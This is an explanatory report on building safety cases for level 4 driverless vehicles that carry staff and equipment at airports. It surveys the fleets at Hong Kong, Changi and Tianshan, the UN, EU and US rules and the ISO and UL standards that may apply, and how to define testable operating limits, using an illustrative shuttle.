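# Safety assurance for level 4 driverless vehicles that carry equipment and staff

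## What these vehicles are and why they need a safety case

A level 4 driverless vehicle drives itself and handles its own failures, with no human standing by to take over, within conditions its makers have stated in advance. Airports were early users. On the airside, the part of an airport behind the security line, vehicles carry bags, cargo, tools and staff over the same few roads all day, mostly at low speed. Since 2019, some of these vehicles have run without drivers. A safety case justifies running them this way. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment.

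### The fleets now running

Hong Kong International Airport runs more than 70 driverless vehicles, according to Airport World's *Efficiency driver* (2026): more than 56 electric tractors, eight patrol cars and six staff shuttle buses. The figures come from the airport's operator, Airport Authority Hong Kong. International Airport Review's *Hong Kong Airport leads world with autonomous vehicle fleet* repeats them almost word for word, so the two articles amount to one source. Steven Yiu, the authority's director of airport operations, told Higgins, a writer for the same magazine, that the fleet started with one vehicle and that the authority aims to have about 100 by the end of 2026 and 200 a few years later.

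The tractors came first, hauling baggage on a dedicated road from 2019, according to *Operationalization of Autonomous Vehicles at the Hong Kong International Airport* (2024), a paper by the local regulator, the Civil Aviation Department of Hong Kong. They started towing cargo through a vehicle tunnel in 2022 and driving up to aircraft stands in 2023. A baggage tractor pulls a string of dollies (unpowered trailers) along one of three programmed routes of 2.7 to 3.5 km, sharing the road with human-driven vehicles. It unhitches the dollies at the stand and drives back to a waiting area. The patrol cars, introduced in 2021, follow the perimeter and raise an alarm if they detect damage to the razor wire or a possible intruder within three metres of the fence. The staff shuttles, introduced in 2023, serve more than 20 workplaces on the apron, the area where aircraft park and load.

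The main motive was to reduce the need for drivers. The regulator mentions a shortage of tractor drivers at a time when a third runway was expanding the airport's operations by more than half. Yiu estimates that each tractor saves four driving positions, presumably because one vehicle needs several drivers to cover its shifts.

The shuttles began service with a "bus operator" on board. The Standard's *Autonomous shuttle bus begins service at HK airport* reported that the authority hoped to withdraw the operator after four to six months. By June 2025 staff buses were running without one. TVB News's *Airport driverless bus service suspended after collision* (2025) reported that nobody was on board either of the two buses involved. The authority now says its whole airside fleet works without manual intervention.

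On public roads it has moved more cautiously. Its Airportcity Link is to carry travellers between the airport and the border port of the Hong Kong-Zhuhai-Macao Bridge. TVB News' *Pilot licence issued for autonomous vehicles for cross-district trial on Airportcity Link* (2025) reported approval for a trial of seven light buses, each with a backup operator on board at all times in the first stage. From 23 July 2026, the Hong Kong Transport Department's legal notice *改變效力公告(1/2026)* (2026) conditionally exempts the trial from several vehicle rules, including those on the driver's compartment and mirrors. Airport Authority Hong Kong schedules the start of service for 2026/27. A separate trial on the airport island moved its backup operators from the vehicles to a remote control centre in July 2026, according to the Hong Kong government's news service in *自動車無人駕駛測試首日運作暢順* (2026). *自動車商業化運作年內接受申請*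 (2026) reported that the Transport Department planned to start accepting applications for commercial operation, a further step, before the end of 2026.

Singapore's Changi Airport has a much smaller fleet. In January 2026, two tractors began moving bags between Terminals 1 and 4 with no driver on board and remote operators watching from a control centre (Pack, *Changi Airport deploys autonomous tractors in airside baggage operations*, 2026). The airport planned to add six more during 2026, to have 24 in total by 2027, and to expand from baggage to cargo and equipment. The ground handler SATS is also piloting vehicles that carry up to 800 kg of cargo between its terminals and freight forwarders' warehouses (The STAT Trade Times, *SATS introduces autonomous cargo vehicles at Changi*, 2026).

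Tianshan airport in Xinjiang, north-western China, is the closest match to Hong Kong in size. It has more than 70 unmanned vehicles, including 20 buses for staff, crew and passengers, according to 孔 (2026), in *无人驾驶先在机场上班了* in the newspaper *21st Century Business Herald*. One Chinese company, UISEE, supplies the driving technology at Hong Kong, Changi and Tianshan, so these three large airports are not independent tests of the idea. Airport World's *Autonomous times* (2026) repeats UISEE's claim that it has driver-free deployments at 21 major airports.

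Most activity elsewhere is still trials and studies. Newark tested shuttles from three firms in the spring of 2026, in an area closed to the public. In October, Euronews' *Flughafen Tallinn testet autonome Shuttlebusse nahe Flugzeugen, treibt Automatisierung voran* (2026) reported shuttle tests close to aircraft in Estonia. A US survey of the technology, *State-of-Technology Review* (2026), lists mowers, de-icing vehicles and self-driving jet bridges among other machines on trial. It finds that experiments are easier in areas such as aprons than on runways and taxiways, where aircraft move fast and regulators watch closely.

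The British project closest to staff transport has no fleet yet. Passenger Terminal Today's *UK backs Fusion Processing to explore driverless airport transportation* (2026) describes a government-backed feasibility study of "no-user-in-charge" vehicles, the British term for vehicles in which nobody on board is responsible for driving. Fusion Processing, the developer leading the study, has in mind a four-seat vehicle, a 12-seat minibus and a 25-seat bus, all supervised from one control centre. Each operator there would monitor up to four vehicles and could drive any of them remotely.

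### Level 4, the automated driving system and drive-by-wire

The newsletter *自動駕駛在本港的最新發展* (2025), from Hong Kong's Electrical and Mechanical Services Department (EMSD), explains that the industry mostly uses two scales to grade driving automation by level, the American SAE J3016 and the Chinese GB/T 40429-2021. The levels differ mainly in who must respond when something goes wrong. At level 2 the system steers and brakes, but a person watches the road constantly. At level 3 the system watches the road, and a person must take over when alerted. At level 4 nobody needs to take over, because the vehicle can bring itself to a safe stop.

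Trade articles blur the meaning of level 4. Higgins defines it as independent operation "in most scenarios", but a level 4 vehicle may be able to handle very few, perhaps one road in dry daylight. It is level 4 because it needs no human rescue within those scenarios. The level describes only how work is divided between human and machine, so a badly built vehicle can still be level 4. An airport that buys a level 4 vehicle therefore knows who is supposed to handle a brake failure, but not how well they will handle it.

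The automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task. Many times a second, it reads its sensors, which on the Hong Kong tractors include lidar (laser ranging), satellite positioning, cameras and a bumper that detects contact. It uses these readings to estimate where the vehicle is and what is around it, then chooses a path and speed and sends commands to the steering, brakes and motor.

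Those commands travel as electrical signals to the steering, brakes and propulsion, with no mechanical link to a driver. This is called drive-by-wire. In an ordinary car, the steering wheel turns a shaft that turns the front wheels, and the brake pedal pushes fluid towards the brakes. If the electrical assistance fails, the driver can still control the car by using more force. In a drive-by-wire vehicle, a driver can't do this when a signal is lost or the power supply fails, so any backup must already be on the vehicle.

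Remote operators at Changi can intervene immediately if needed. The vehicle is still level 4 as long as it reaches a safe state without them. If its safety depends on their intervention, the safety case must also show that their attention and the radio link are reliable.

### An invented shuttle for the worked examples

Safety arguments quickly become vague without specific figures, so the table describes an invented shuttle. Its capacity and hours are taken from the first driverless staff bus at Hong Kong's airport, which carried 14 passengers and ran 12 hours a day, according to RTHK's *Driverless staff bus starts running at airport* (2023). The other values are plausible round numbers.

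| Feature | Illustrative shuttle |
|---|---|
| Use | Takes airport workers to their workplaces, with equipment such as tool cases and spare parts |
| Capacity | 14 seats |
| Control | Level 4 ADS, drive-by-wire, nobody on board in charge |
| Width | 2.1 m |
| Lane width | 3.5 m |
| Top speed | 20 km/h (5.6 m/s) |
| Route | 2 km airport service route |
| Hours | 12 a day |

In the middle of its lane, the shuttle has (3.5 − 2.1) / 2 = 0.7 m to spare on each side. Its top speed of 20 km/h is slow for a road vehicle, but if a steering fault leaves it pointing five degrees off the line of the lane at that speed, it drifts sideways at about half a metre per second and crosses the lane edge in roughly a second and a half.

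### What a driver supplies without anyone asking

Drivers prevent crashes as well as cause them, and a vehicle with no driver loses that protection. The usual case for automation starts from drivers' mistakes. Passenger Terminal Today, for example, repeats the familiar figure that human error accounts for around 90% of road accidents, and infers that autonomy removes a major risk. That figure covers only crashes that happened, and hardly anyone records the ones that drivers prevented.

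Every developer sets out to replace the obvious part of the driver's job, which is watching for people and aircraft. Other parts are easier to miss because no job description lists them. For example, the driver is a backup for much of the vehicle. When the brake pedal goes soft, a driver pumps it, reaches for the parking brake and steers somewhere harmless, all without a procedure. The Tianshan vehicles automate some of this. After a braking command, the system checks whether the vehicle slowed, and a second braking mechanism engages if it did not.

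Drivers also judge conditions. They notice a sheen on the road or fog thickening at the far end of the apron, and they slow down or refuse to set out. An ADS needs written limits and a way to measure whether conditions are within them. Publicity for these fleets tends not to mention such limits. Pack reports that Changi's tractors can work in "all weather conditions", and the Civil Aviation Department of Hong Kong describes the vehicles at its own airport in nearly the same words. Neither airport has winters like Xinjiang's, where temperatures fall to 20 or 30 degrees below zero. 孔 reports that the weather there has often changed by the time engineers have collected data and adjusted the software, so some abilities take several winters to acquire.

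The vehicle must also determine its own position. A human driver can see the lane and notice when it has disappeared. Large parts of an apron lack continuous markings, and aircraft taking off and landing can disturb satellite signals. UISEE uses at least six positioning methods at Tianshan, which is reassuring only to the extent that they fail independently, and the number of methods does not establish that. The vehicle must be able to detect when its position estimate has become unreliable, whereas a lost human usually notices without effort.

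The driver's last contribution goes beyond driving to looking after the passengers and load. A driver waits for everyone to sit down, notices an unsecured tool case, brakes gently when someone is standing, and calls for help when someone faints. Hong Kong's tractors do a little of this for baggage by detecting overloads and monitoring the dollies with cameras, but a vehicle that carries workers and heavy equipment in the same cabin needs to do more.

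### Claim, argument and evidence

Without a driver, somebody has to state and prove that each of these services is still provided. A safety case does this with claims, evidence and an argument. A claim is a statement that could turn out false, such as "if the main brake fails at 20 km/h with a full load, the shuttle still stops within a stated distance". Evidence is what people have measured or analysed, such as wiring diagrams and tests in which engineers disable the main brake on a wet road. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. In this example, it might be that the second brake has its own power supply and controller, so no single event disables both brakes, and that the tests covered the heaviest load and the most slippery surface the shuttle will meet.

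The argument is the part people most often leave unwritten, and it can fail even when all the evidence is correct. If both brakes turn out to draw on the same battery, the claim fails even though every test result is still true. A mileage total, such as the three million kilometres that Hong Kong's operator reports, has a related weakness because it does not show how often the back-ups had to work.

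| What a driver supplies | Claim about the shuttle | What would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Back-up for failed parts | After any single failure in steering, braking, power or computing, it keeps to its lane and stops safely | A main part and its back-up that share a battery, a connector or a software fault |
| Judgement of conditions | It detects that weather, light or traffic is leaving the stated limits, and slows or stops in time | Ice or fog that no sensor measures |
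| Sense of position | Its position error stays small enough for the lane, or it stops before the error grows too large | Several positioning methods that rely on one map or one set of satellites |
| Care of passengers and load | Workers come to no harm when it brakes hard, halts between stops or opens its doors | A standing passenger or loose tool case that nothing on board detects |

The words "in a stated environment" matter because airports change their driving rules and ground markings to suit these vehicles. Hong Kong rewrote its airside driving rules so that all traffic except emergency and recovery vehicles must give way to driverless vehicles. Changi painted special zones on the ground. A shuttle that is safe under such rules may not be safe at an airport without them, so its safety case has to state the rules it depends on.

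Regulators have made similar demands. According to the Civil Aviation Department of Hong Kong, driverless vehicles arrived with no proven safety record and no settled international standards, so the department worked with the airport authority to set acceptance criteria for each type of vehicle. These covered accurate positioning, obstacle detection, proper reaction and the resilience of the whole system. The list closely matches the table above but has no separate entry for passengers and load. The department also required procedures for emergency response. David Keene, chief executive of the British vehicle maker Aurrigo, told Airport World after a demonstration to American and British regulators at Cincinnati's airport that authorities now want detailed insight into safety cases. Keene has a commercial interest, but Hong Kong's regulator made a similar request in 2024, when it urged the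 International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation body, to develop guidance and standards for driverless vehicles at airports.

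## Finding out which standards and approvals apply

About a dozen laws, circulars and standards might now apply to an airport shuttle, though most were written for other kinds of vehicle. Laws bind everyone they cover, but a standard from a body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is binding only if a law, a regulator or a contract adopts it. Four facts about the vehicle and its route largely determine which ones apply.

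### Four questions about the vehicle and its route

*Is the route on a public road, a closed site or both?* Road-vehicle law mostly applies to public roads. US federal safety standards, for example, cover vehicles made primarily for public streets, roads and highways, so they don't cover a shuttle built only for an airport apron. A privately owned road can count as public if anyone may drive on it, so land ownership is a poor guide. A fence and a guarded gate are better evidence that a site is closed, though the local legal definition decides. A mixed route counts as public, so a shuttle that crosses 30 metres of public road between two gates needs the same permissions as one that drives on public roads all day.

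*Is the vehicle legally a road vehicle or an industrial machine?* The law does not always classify a vehicle by what it resembles, even when a baggage tractor looks like a factory tow tractor or a 14-seat shuttle is in effect a small bus. The EU's framework law on vehicle approval, Regulation 2018/858, lets manufacturers choose whether to seek road approval for vehicles designed mainly for airports, ports, quarries or construction sites. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) extends that option to the automated driving system (ADS). If a manufacturer does not seek road approval, the vehicle may instead fall under machinery law, which has different standards and a different authority.

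*Does it carry people?* A vehicle for staff and equipment could be a passenger vehicle or a goods vehicle, and UN definitions include a formula to tell them apart. A vehicle counts as a goods vehicle only if, among other conditions,

P − (M + 68N) > 68N

where P is its maximum permitted mass in kilograms, M is its own mass ready to drive, and N is the number of passengers, at 68 kg each. In other words, with every seat full it must still be able to carry more weight in cargo than in people. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks UN vehicle rules, reproduces an amendment of November 2025 that also caps N at seven for one new class of driverless vehicle. For other vehicles the cap is six, presumably because the formula leaves the driver out of the count. The illustrative shuttle has 14 seats, so it is a passenger vehicle however many tool cases it carries. A six-seat version that could take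 more than 408 kg of tools on top of its passengers could be a goods vehicle.

*Does the vehicle lack manual controls?* Older vehicle rules were written for vehicles with a driver's seat, and specify what the driver must be able to see and reach. A vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals cannot meet some of these rules, so it needs an exemption or amended rules. Keeping the controls avoids much of this problem.

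| Question | Illustrative shuttle | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Public road, closed site or both? | Closed: all 2 km lie behind the security line | The airport's rules and the aviation regulator's acceptance matter most |
| Road vehicle or machine? | Built as a small bus, used as a site vehicle | Road-vehicle standards suit its engineering, but local machinery law may still apply |
| Does it carry people? | Yes, up to 14 | A standard for goods-only machines leaves out its passengers |
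| Does it lack manual controls? | Yes, it has no steering wheel or pedals | No exemption needed on the apron in most places, but probably needed on a public road |

Workplace-safety law applies whatever the answers are, because the passengers are at work. The answers can change after the vehicle enters service. For example, if the airport extends the route to a bus station outside the fence, the first answer changes, and the shuttle needs road approvals that nobody applied for when it was built.

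### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, WP.29, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations, approved two sets of rules on automated driving systems, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that Regulation 185 would enter into force in about a month.

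Regulation 185 is still a draft in the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying 1958 treaty object within six months, so it cannot take effect before about 30 January 2027. Nobody can grant an approval under it before then, so a vehicle advertised in December 2026 as "approved to Regulation 185" cannot have that approval.

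Once in force, Regulation 185 will support type approval, in which an authority in one country approves a vehicle design and other countries that apply the regulation recognise the approval. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) explains that such UN regulations bind the EU under international law. The EU's approval system uses them either as requirements or as alternatives to EU legislation, and a manufacturer will need to check which applies to Regulation 185.

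Global Technical Regulation 26 belongs to a second treaty, from 1998, which suits countries such as the United States that do not issue type approvals. The regulation puts no direct duty on manufacturers. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal vehicle-safety regulator, each treaty country is expected to start adopting some or all of the text into its own law, but may decline if it gives written reasons. China, which also takes part through the 1998 treaty, told the drafting group in January that its national regulation would follow the global draft and add more detailed provisions. Tianshan's suppliers should therefore watch the Chinese text more closely than the UN one.

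Regulation 185 and the global regulation cover much the same vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Regulation 185 applies to passenger and goods vehicles of every size (categories M1 to M3 and N1 to N3) and to two classes of light vehicle, L6 and L7. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the global regulation covers categories 1 and 2, the equivalent passenger and goods classes. A 14-seat shuttle falls within both if a country requires it to have road approval.

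Both sets of rules mainly set a goal and require the manufacturer to argue that it has met it. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 in March 2026 that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management system, safety case and in-service monitoring than on fixed tests with pass marks. A safety management system is how an organisation finds, decides on and follows up risks, and auditors check it separately from the vehicle. The overall target is the safety of a competent and careful human driver, and manufacturers must explain how they make this target measurable.

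This gives an unusual vehicle a fair chance of approval, since no test track has to match its shape or speed. It also leaves assessors a lot of room to disagree, and a guidance document meant to reduce disagreement is not due for adoption until March 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom listed mismatches within Regulation 185 in September 2026, including requirements with no matching assessment provision and assessments with no matching requirement. A second phase of drafting is set to cover remote assistance, the description of operating limits and systems built around a single end-to-end AI model, with proposals due by January 2029.

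One item on that list, whether a single approval of the ADS could cover every vehicle that uses it, matters a great deal to airports, since Hong Kong, Changi and Tianshan all use UISEE's driving technology. The United Kingdom and its approval agency have proposed exploring this because it would avoid repeated assessments. They also see problems, such as that a supplier might withhold information from the vehicle maker or that it might be unclear who is legally responsible. For now, even if an ADS has a good record in a baggage tractor, it has no UN approval that would also cover its use in a staff bus.

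### Rewriting old rules for vehicles with no driver's seat

Dozens of older regulations on brakes, lamps, seats and glass still apply to a vehicle with no steering wheel, so new rules on the driving system are not enough by themselves. In response, WP.29 adopted two supplemental vehicle categories in November 2025, X and Y, which correspond to driverless passenger and commercial vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, *RE3*, 2025). The parallel vote under the 1998 treaty also passed, with the United States abstaining.

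WP.29 then amended the older regulations. GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) counts 92 proposed amendments across 88 regulations by June 2026. Work on crash protection for category Y and on a lamp to show that a vehicle is driving itself was still unfinished. The rules now permit small shuttles in principle, but the expert groups concluded that urban shuttles may not fit the existing categories well and might later need their own.

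### The EU's own regulation

EU Regulation 2022/1426 has set binding rules for driverless vehicles in every member state since 2022. It covers passenger and goods vehicles in three uses: transport within a predefined area, "hub-to-hub" trips along a predefined route with fixed ends, and automated valet parking. The shuttle would fit the first or second. Manufacturers must document their safety concept and management system for authorities to assess, and the vehicle must also meet performance requirements and pass tests based on traffic scenarios.

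Approval of the ADS does not give an operator permission to run a service. Member states keep the power to regulate how these vehicles circulate and how local transport services operate, and no state has to designate a route for them. The city next to the airport could still refuse to allow a fully approved shuttle.

EU law also limits how many driverless vehicles can be registered under its special scheme. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) confirms a cap of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year. The cap worries robotaxi companies but hardly matters to an airport, since Hong Kong's planned fleet of 200 would use less than a seventh of one year's allowance.

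The same 2026 regulation prepares for lifting the cap on valet parking, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026) adds valet parking to the approvals available for unlimited production. A shuttle maker could not apply under this heading, because it covers parking applications and the shuttle takes people to work, even though the shuttle's top speed of 20 km/h is within the 30 km/h limit. The valet-parking annex is still worth reading for its step-by-step test scenarios, such as placing the smallest object the system is said to detect just behind a curve or near the top of a ramp, but it leaves the pass and fail criteria to the approval authority.

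### Exemptions in the United States

US manufacturers certify their own vehicles against the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which mostly prescribe tests for features such as brakes, lamps and crash protection. No federal standard yet tests how well an automated system drives. The legal difficulty for a vehicle with no steering wheel therefore comes from the older equipment rules, and the vehicle could in principle comply with all federal vehicle law even if it drives badly.

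Zoox, which Amazon owns, received the first commercial exemption for a purpose-built robotaxi in July 2026. Its vehicle seats four passengers facing each other and drives in either direction. Walford (2026) reported in *NHTSA Exempts Zoox for Driver-free & Steering-Wheel-Free Paid Rides* that the exemption covers eight standards and up to 2,500 vehicles a year. It runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 (NHTSA, 2026), so Zoox can put at most 5,000 vehicles on the road under it.

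NHTSA granted the exemption on a narrow legal basis, which was that complying with the standards on matters such as wipers, rear visibility and light-vehicle brakes would have kept Zoox from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as a compliant one. The agency also attached an oversight condition, binding only on Zoox, under which it issues "Operational Authorizations" that it can update and expand. This gives it some control over where and how the vehicles run. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) cited the passage in the ruling where the agency acknowledges its limited authority over autonomous vehicles, and argued that Tesla could now be more confident of doing without an exemption.

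Zoox still had to meet state requirements after it received federal permission. It could begin charging passengers in Las Vegas, but in San Francisco it first needed permits from two California agencies. Waymo has not needed the same kind of federal exemption because its cars keep their steering wheels and pedals.

A US airport that kept the example shuttle inside its fence would need none of this for the vehicle itself. The missing steering wheel would matter if the route crossed a public road. NHTSA plans to rewrite several standards and expects that this may make individual exemptions unnecessary. It has also begun work on performance standards for automated driving, and is collecting comments until July 2027 on new voluntary guidance that may include a chapter on safety cases.

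Members of Congress have proposed a bill that would require safety cases for driverless trucks. It imposes no duty unless enacted, and even then it would not automatically apply to a staff bus. American operators who write a safety case for a shuttle today do so because an airport, an insurer or a state asks for one, or because they want to know whether the vehicle is safe.

### Airside, the aviation regulator decides

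On a closed apron, the most important document may come from the aviation regulator rather than a vehicle approval authority. Singapore's aviation regulator, for example, has a circular on driverless vehicles airside, AC 139-7-7 Rev 1, which includes a test programme. An advisory circular is guidance on how to satisfy the regulator. It has less legal force than a regulation, but that makes little difference to an applicant who needs the regulator's acceptance.

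The circular's list of standards is out of date. It names ISO/PAS 21448, a preliminary specification from 2019 that ISO replaced with a full standard in 2022. ISO/PAS 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is not good enough. It was intended mainly for driver-assistance systems at levels 1 and 2, and it states that higher levels might need additional measures. The list also omits UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083, the two documents that deal most directly with how to argue that an automated vehicle is safe.

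An applicant who followed the list exactly would use a superseded document about a different kind of vehicle. It would be better to use the 2022 edition, give the regulator a short table matching its clauses to the 2019 ones, and ask for written agreement before testing starts. The list omits UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083, but that doesn't prevent an applicant from using them as well.

Hong Kong's criteria fit more closely because they are set separately for each type of vehicle. However, a supplier that has met one airport's requirements cannot assume that the next airport's will be the same.

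### The voluntary standards

None of the standards in the table is legally binding on its own. A regulator can refer to one, as Singapore's does, or a site operator can write one into a purchase contract. After an accident, a court may treat one as evidence of good practice.

| Standard | Scope | Method | Fit with the illustrative shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/TS 5083:2025 | Safety of level 3 and 4 automated driving systems on road vehicles, from design to validation | Process and guidance | Good; a technical specification, one step below a full standard |
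| UL 4600, third edition (2023) | Autonomous products that rely on no human driver, mainly vehicles | Argued goal: a safety case with prompts for what it must consider | Good, on public roads or closed sites |
| ISO 26262:2018 | Faults in electrical and electronic systems of series-production road vehicles | Process, with stricter methods for worse hazards | Good for steering, brakes and power, though an apron-only vehicle may fall outside the formal scope |
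| ISO 21448:2022 | Hazards in road vehicles where nothing has broken, such as a sensor that misses a person | Process | Good for perception and misuse |
| ISO 22737:2021 | Level 4 systems on predefined routes at up to 32 km/h | Performance requirements and prescribed tests | Closest match in speed and route |
| ISO 3691-4:2023 | Driverless industrial trucks | Prescribed safety functions and checks | Partial; closer to a baggage tractor |
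| ISO 17757 | Autonomous earth-moving and mining machines, with their supporting systems and site | Safety requirements and guidance | Outside scope, but useful on site layout and access |

ISO 3691-4 includes trucks that carry riders who are neither drivers nor operators, although buyers often assume it covers only machines that move goods. A driverless tractor with a seat for a technician can therefore fall within it. The standard does not cover the additional hazards of public roads or of carrying people other than the intended riders. A cabin holding fourteen workers and loose equipment is very different from the machines its drafters had in mind, so a certificate to this standard would be weak evidence of the workers' safety.

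ISO 22737 sets minimum performance for vehicles like the shuttle, whose speed of 20 km/h and fixed 2 km route are well within the standard's limits. Passing its tests is useful evidence, but it cannot show how likely the brakes are to fail in the fifth year of service, or whether the test conditions resembled those on the shuttle's apron.

### How the standards fit together

The four road-vehicle standards on safety engineering overlap less than their titles suggest. Suppose the shuttle hits a worker in a dark rain jacket. If the brakes didn't respond because a controller failed, ISO 26262 covers the cause. If every part worked but the lidar returned too few points from the wet jacket, ISO 21448 covers it. ISO/TS 5083 connects both kinds of work to the rest of an automated driving system's development, including validation. UL 4600 is used to test the finished safety argument, for instance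 by checking whether anyone considered workers in rain jackets.

A developer can therefore use all four without repeating the work for each. The usual mistake is to treat one as a substitute for another. For example, a supplier may offer an ISO 26262 certificate for a steering controller as proof that the shuttle is safe, but the certificate covers only faults in that controller, under assumptions about the vehicle that the buyer has to check.

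### Where they conflict

Machinery and road-vehicle standards grade reliability on different scales. ISO 26262 uses automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL), from A to D, and ISO 3691-4 uses performance levels (PL), from a to e. The scales are based on different ways of judging risk, and no official table converts one to the other. A shuttle with a bus maker's brakes and a factory-robot maker's laser scanner will have both kinds of certificate, and whoever writes the safety case has to explain why the combination is good enough.

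The instruments also differ in which driver they compare the vehicle with. Regulation 2022/1426 defines unreasonable risk as an increase in risk over a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service, while the UN rules use a competent and careful driver. If the drivers at an airport are often tired or hurried, a shuttle that is only as safe as they are could pass the European comparison but fail the UN one. A safety case that might need to satisfy both should aim to meet the stricter comparison.

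Remote driving causes a sharper conflict, because the rules differ on whether a design is allowed at all. Under the EU regulation, a "remote intervention operator" may ask the vehicle to stop or confirm a manoeuvre it has proposed, but must not drive it. In Fusion Processing's British concept, operators can drive any of the vehicles from a control centre, which does not fit that role. The UN rules do not yet have settled terms for remote operation. In October 2026 the United Kingdom proposed separating remote termination, fleet management, assistance and driving, and agreeing on definitions before writing any new requirements. A buyer who wants to use the same vehicles in several countries should find out early whether the safety case depends on remote driving.

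### A basis to write into the contract

Little binding law covers the apron, so the site operator and the supplier have to choose which standards to follow and record their choice. For the illustrative shuttle, a sensible choice is ISO/TS 5083 as the framework, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for the hazard work, ISO 22737 for a minimum set of tests, and UL 4600 to check that the safety argument is complete. The aviation regulator's acceptance criteria also apply, and take precedence where they are stricter. Clauses of ISO 3691-4 apply to any part of the vehicle that works like a machine, such as a powered lift for heavy equipment, but only after an engineer has checked that each clause makes sense there.

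The contract should name the edition and date of each standard, as Singapore's list shows. It should also state who pays if a new edition appears before delivery. Regulation 185 does not apply to a vehicle that stays behind the fence, but organising the documents under its headings from the start would take little effort. If the airport later wants the shuttle to reach that bus station, the manufacturer will already have much of the material a road authority is likely to ask for.

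## Defining where and when the vehicle may drive

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the automated driving system (ADS) may drive, including places, speeds, weather and traffic. It determines how much evidence the rest of the safety case needs. If the ODD includes rain at night, the supplier needs evidence that the sensors can detect a person in those conditions. If the ODD excludes rain at night, the vehicle needs a dependable way to detect when rain or darkness has arrived.

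### Limits that somebody can test

A testable entry in the operational design domain (ODD) has a condition, a measurable limit and a sensor or procedure that detects when the limit is reached. "Suitable for light rain" has only the condition. Two engineers on the same apron could disagree about whether the rain was light, and the shuttle would have no way to determine it.

A numerical limit on rain may not be enough if the rate is averaged over an hour. *Safety and SOTIF Assessment Report* (Kivikangas, Koskinen et al., 2024) describes tests of driverless freight vehicles for an EU project called AWARD. It uses a meteorological scale on which rain is light below 2.5 mm/h, moderate up to 7.6 mm/h and heavy above that, averaged over an hour. But a three-minute cloudburst at 100 mm/h drops only 5 mm, so if the rest of the hour is dry, the hour counts as moderate. A shuttle limited to moderate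 rain on this scale could drive through the cloudburst without leaving its ODD. The AWARD testers allowed for this by setting their artificial rain to peak rates of 20, 30 and 100 mm/h. An ODD should likewise specify an averaging time of about a minute next to its rain limit.

Two standards help authors avoid leaving conditions out. The British standards body BSI published PAS 1883 in 2020, and ISO 34503 followed in 2023 with a similar structure. Both are taxonomies, which sort conditions under three headings:

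- scenery, such as road layout, junctions, tunnels and roadworks
- environmental conditions, such as weather, dust, light and connectivity
- dynamic elements, meaning other traffic and the vehicle's own motion

ISO 34503 also gives a format for writing the ODD. A statement in this format can include a condition, exclude it, or allow it only in combination with another, such as rain at reduced speed. Both standards are about roads, so an airport has to add its own entries for jet blast and aircraft crossings. Roadworks are an awkward fit for the scenery category, which also includes bridges, because they can appear overnight.

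The ODD describes the conditions the designers intended the vehicle for, which may differ from those on its actual route. HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), written for the British transport department, therefore recommends a second description, the "target operating domain", for a named location. For example, the shuttle's ODD might allow slopes of up to 6%, while its target operating domain gives the location and gradient (4%) of the steepest slope on the 2 km route. Comparing the two exposes mismatches before the first trip. The report also rules out approving a vehicle for a route in Milton Keynes if all its testing took place in Greenwich and Coventry.

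### The AWARD matrix

Setting a separate limit for each condition allows the vehicle to drive when all of them are at their limits at once. A shuttle that can handle heavy rain, strong wind or darkness alone may not handle all three together at an aircraft crossing.

AWARD's engineers used a matrix to find such combinations for four vehicles, one of them an airport baggage tractor. They listed the road types, road shapes, surfaces, weather, light and obstacles each vehicle might meet. They scored each item 0, 0.5 or 1 for exposure (how likely it is) and for severity (how much harm it could do). Then they generated every combination, deleted the impossible ones and ranked the rest by their combined scores. The lists produced more than 1,000 combinations for each vehicle, and the highest-ranked ones became the basis of the test plan.

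The scoring is coarse. In the project's sample ratings, an icy road gets 0.5 for exposure and 1 for severity, and a dry road gets 1 and 0.5, so multiplying the two scores would rank the roads equally. That is tolerable for choosing tests, which is what AWARD used the matrix for, but not for deciding whether a vehicle should drive on ice. For the shuttle, the matrix would be most useful for finding the worst combinations of conditions within the ODD. The supplier then has to test each combination or exclude it with a combined limit.

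### A sample ODD for the shuttle

The limits below are invented but plausible, and a real supplier would have to support each one with test results. The last column shows whether each limit is a permanent exclusion or a condition that can change.

| Condition | Limit | What detects it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route | The surveyed 2 km only; no public road | Map boundary and positioning system | Permanent |
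| Surface and gradient | Paved; slope up to 6% | Survey, repeated after resurfacing | Permanent |
| Load | 14 seated passengers, total mass within limit, equipment strapped down | Seat and axle-load sensors, cabin camera | Before departure, then while driving |
| Speed | 20 km/h | Wheel-speed sensors | While driving |
| Light | Daylight, or night with the apron floodlights on | Light sensor, fault notices from the airport | While driving |
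| Rain | 20 mm/h, averaged over one minute | Roof rain gauge; lidar check on fixed poles | While driving |
| Fog | Visibility of at least 100 m | Airport visibility meter; lidar check on fixed poles | While driving |
| Ice, snow or standing water | None | Morning inspection, surface-temperature sensors, cameras | Before departure, then while driving |
| Wind | Gusts up to 15 m/s | Airport weather station, roof wind gauge | While driving |
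| Jet blast | No running engine aimed at the route within the airport's blast distance | Data on which aircraft are starting engines; cameras that look for their red beacons | Before each exposed stretch |
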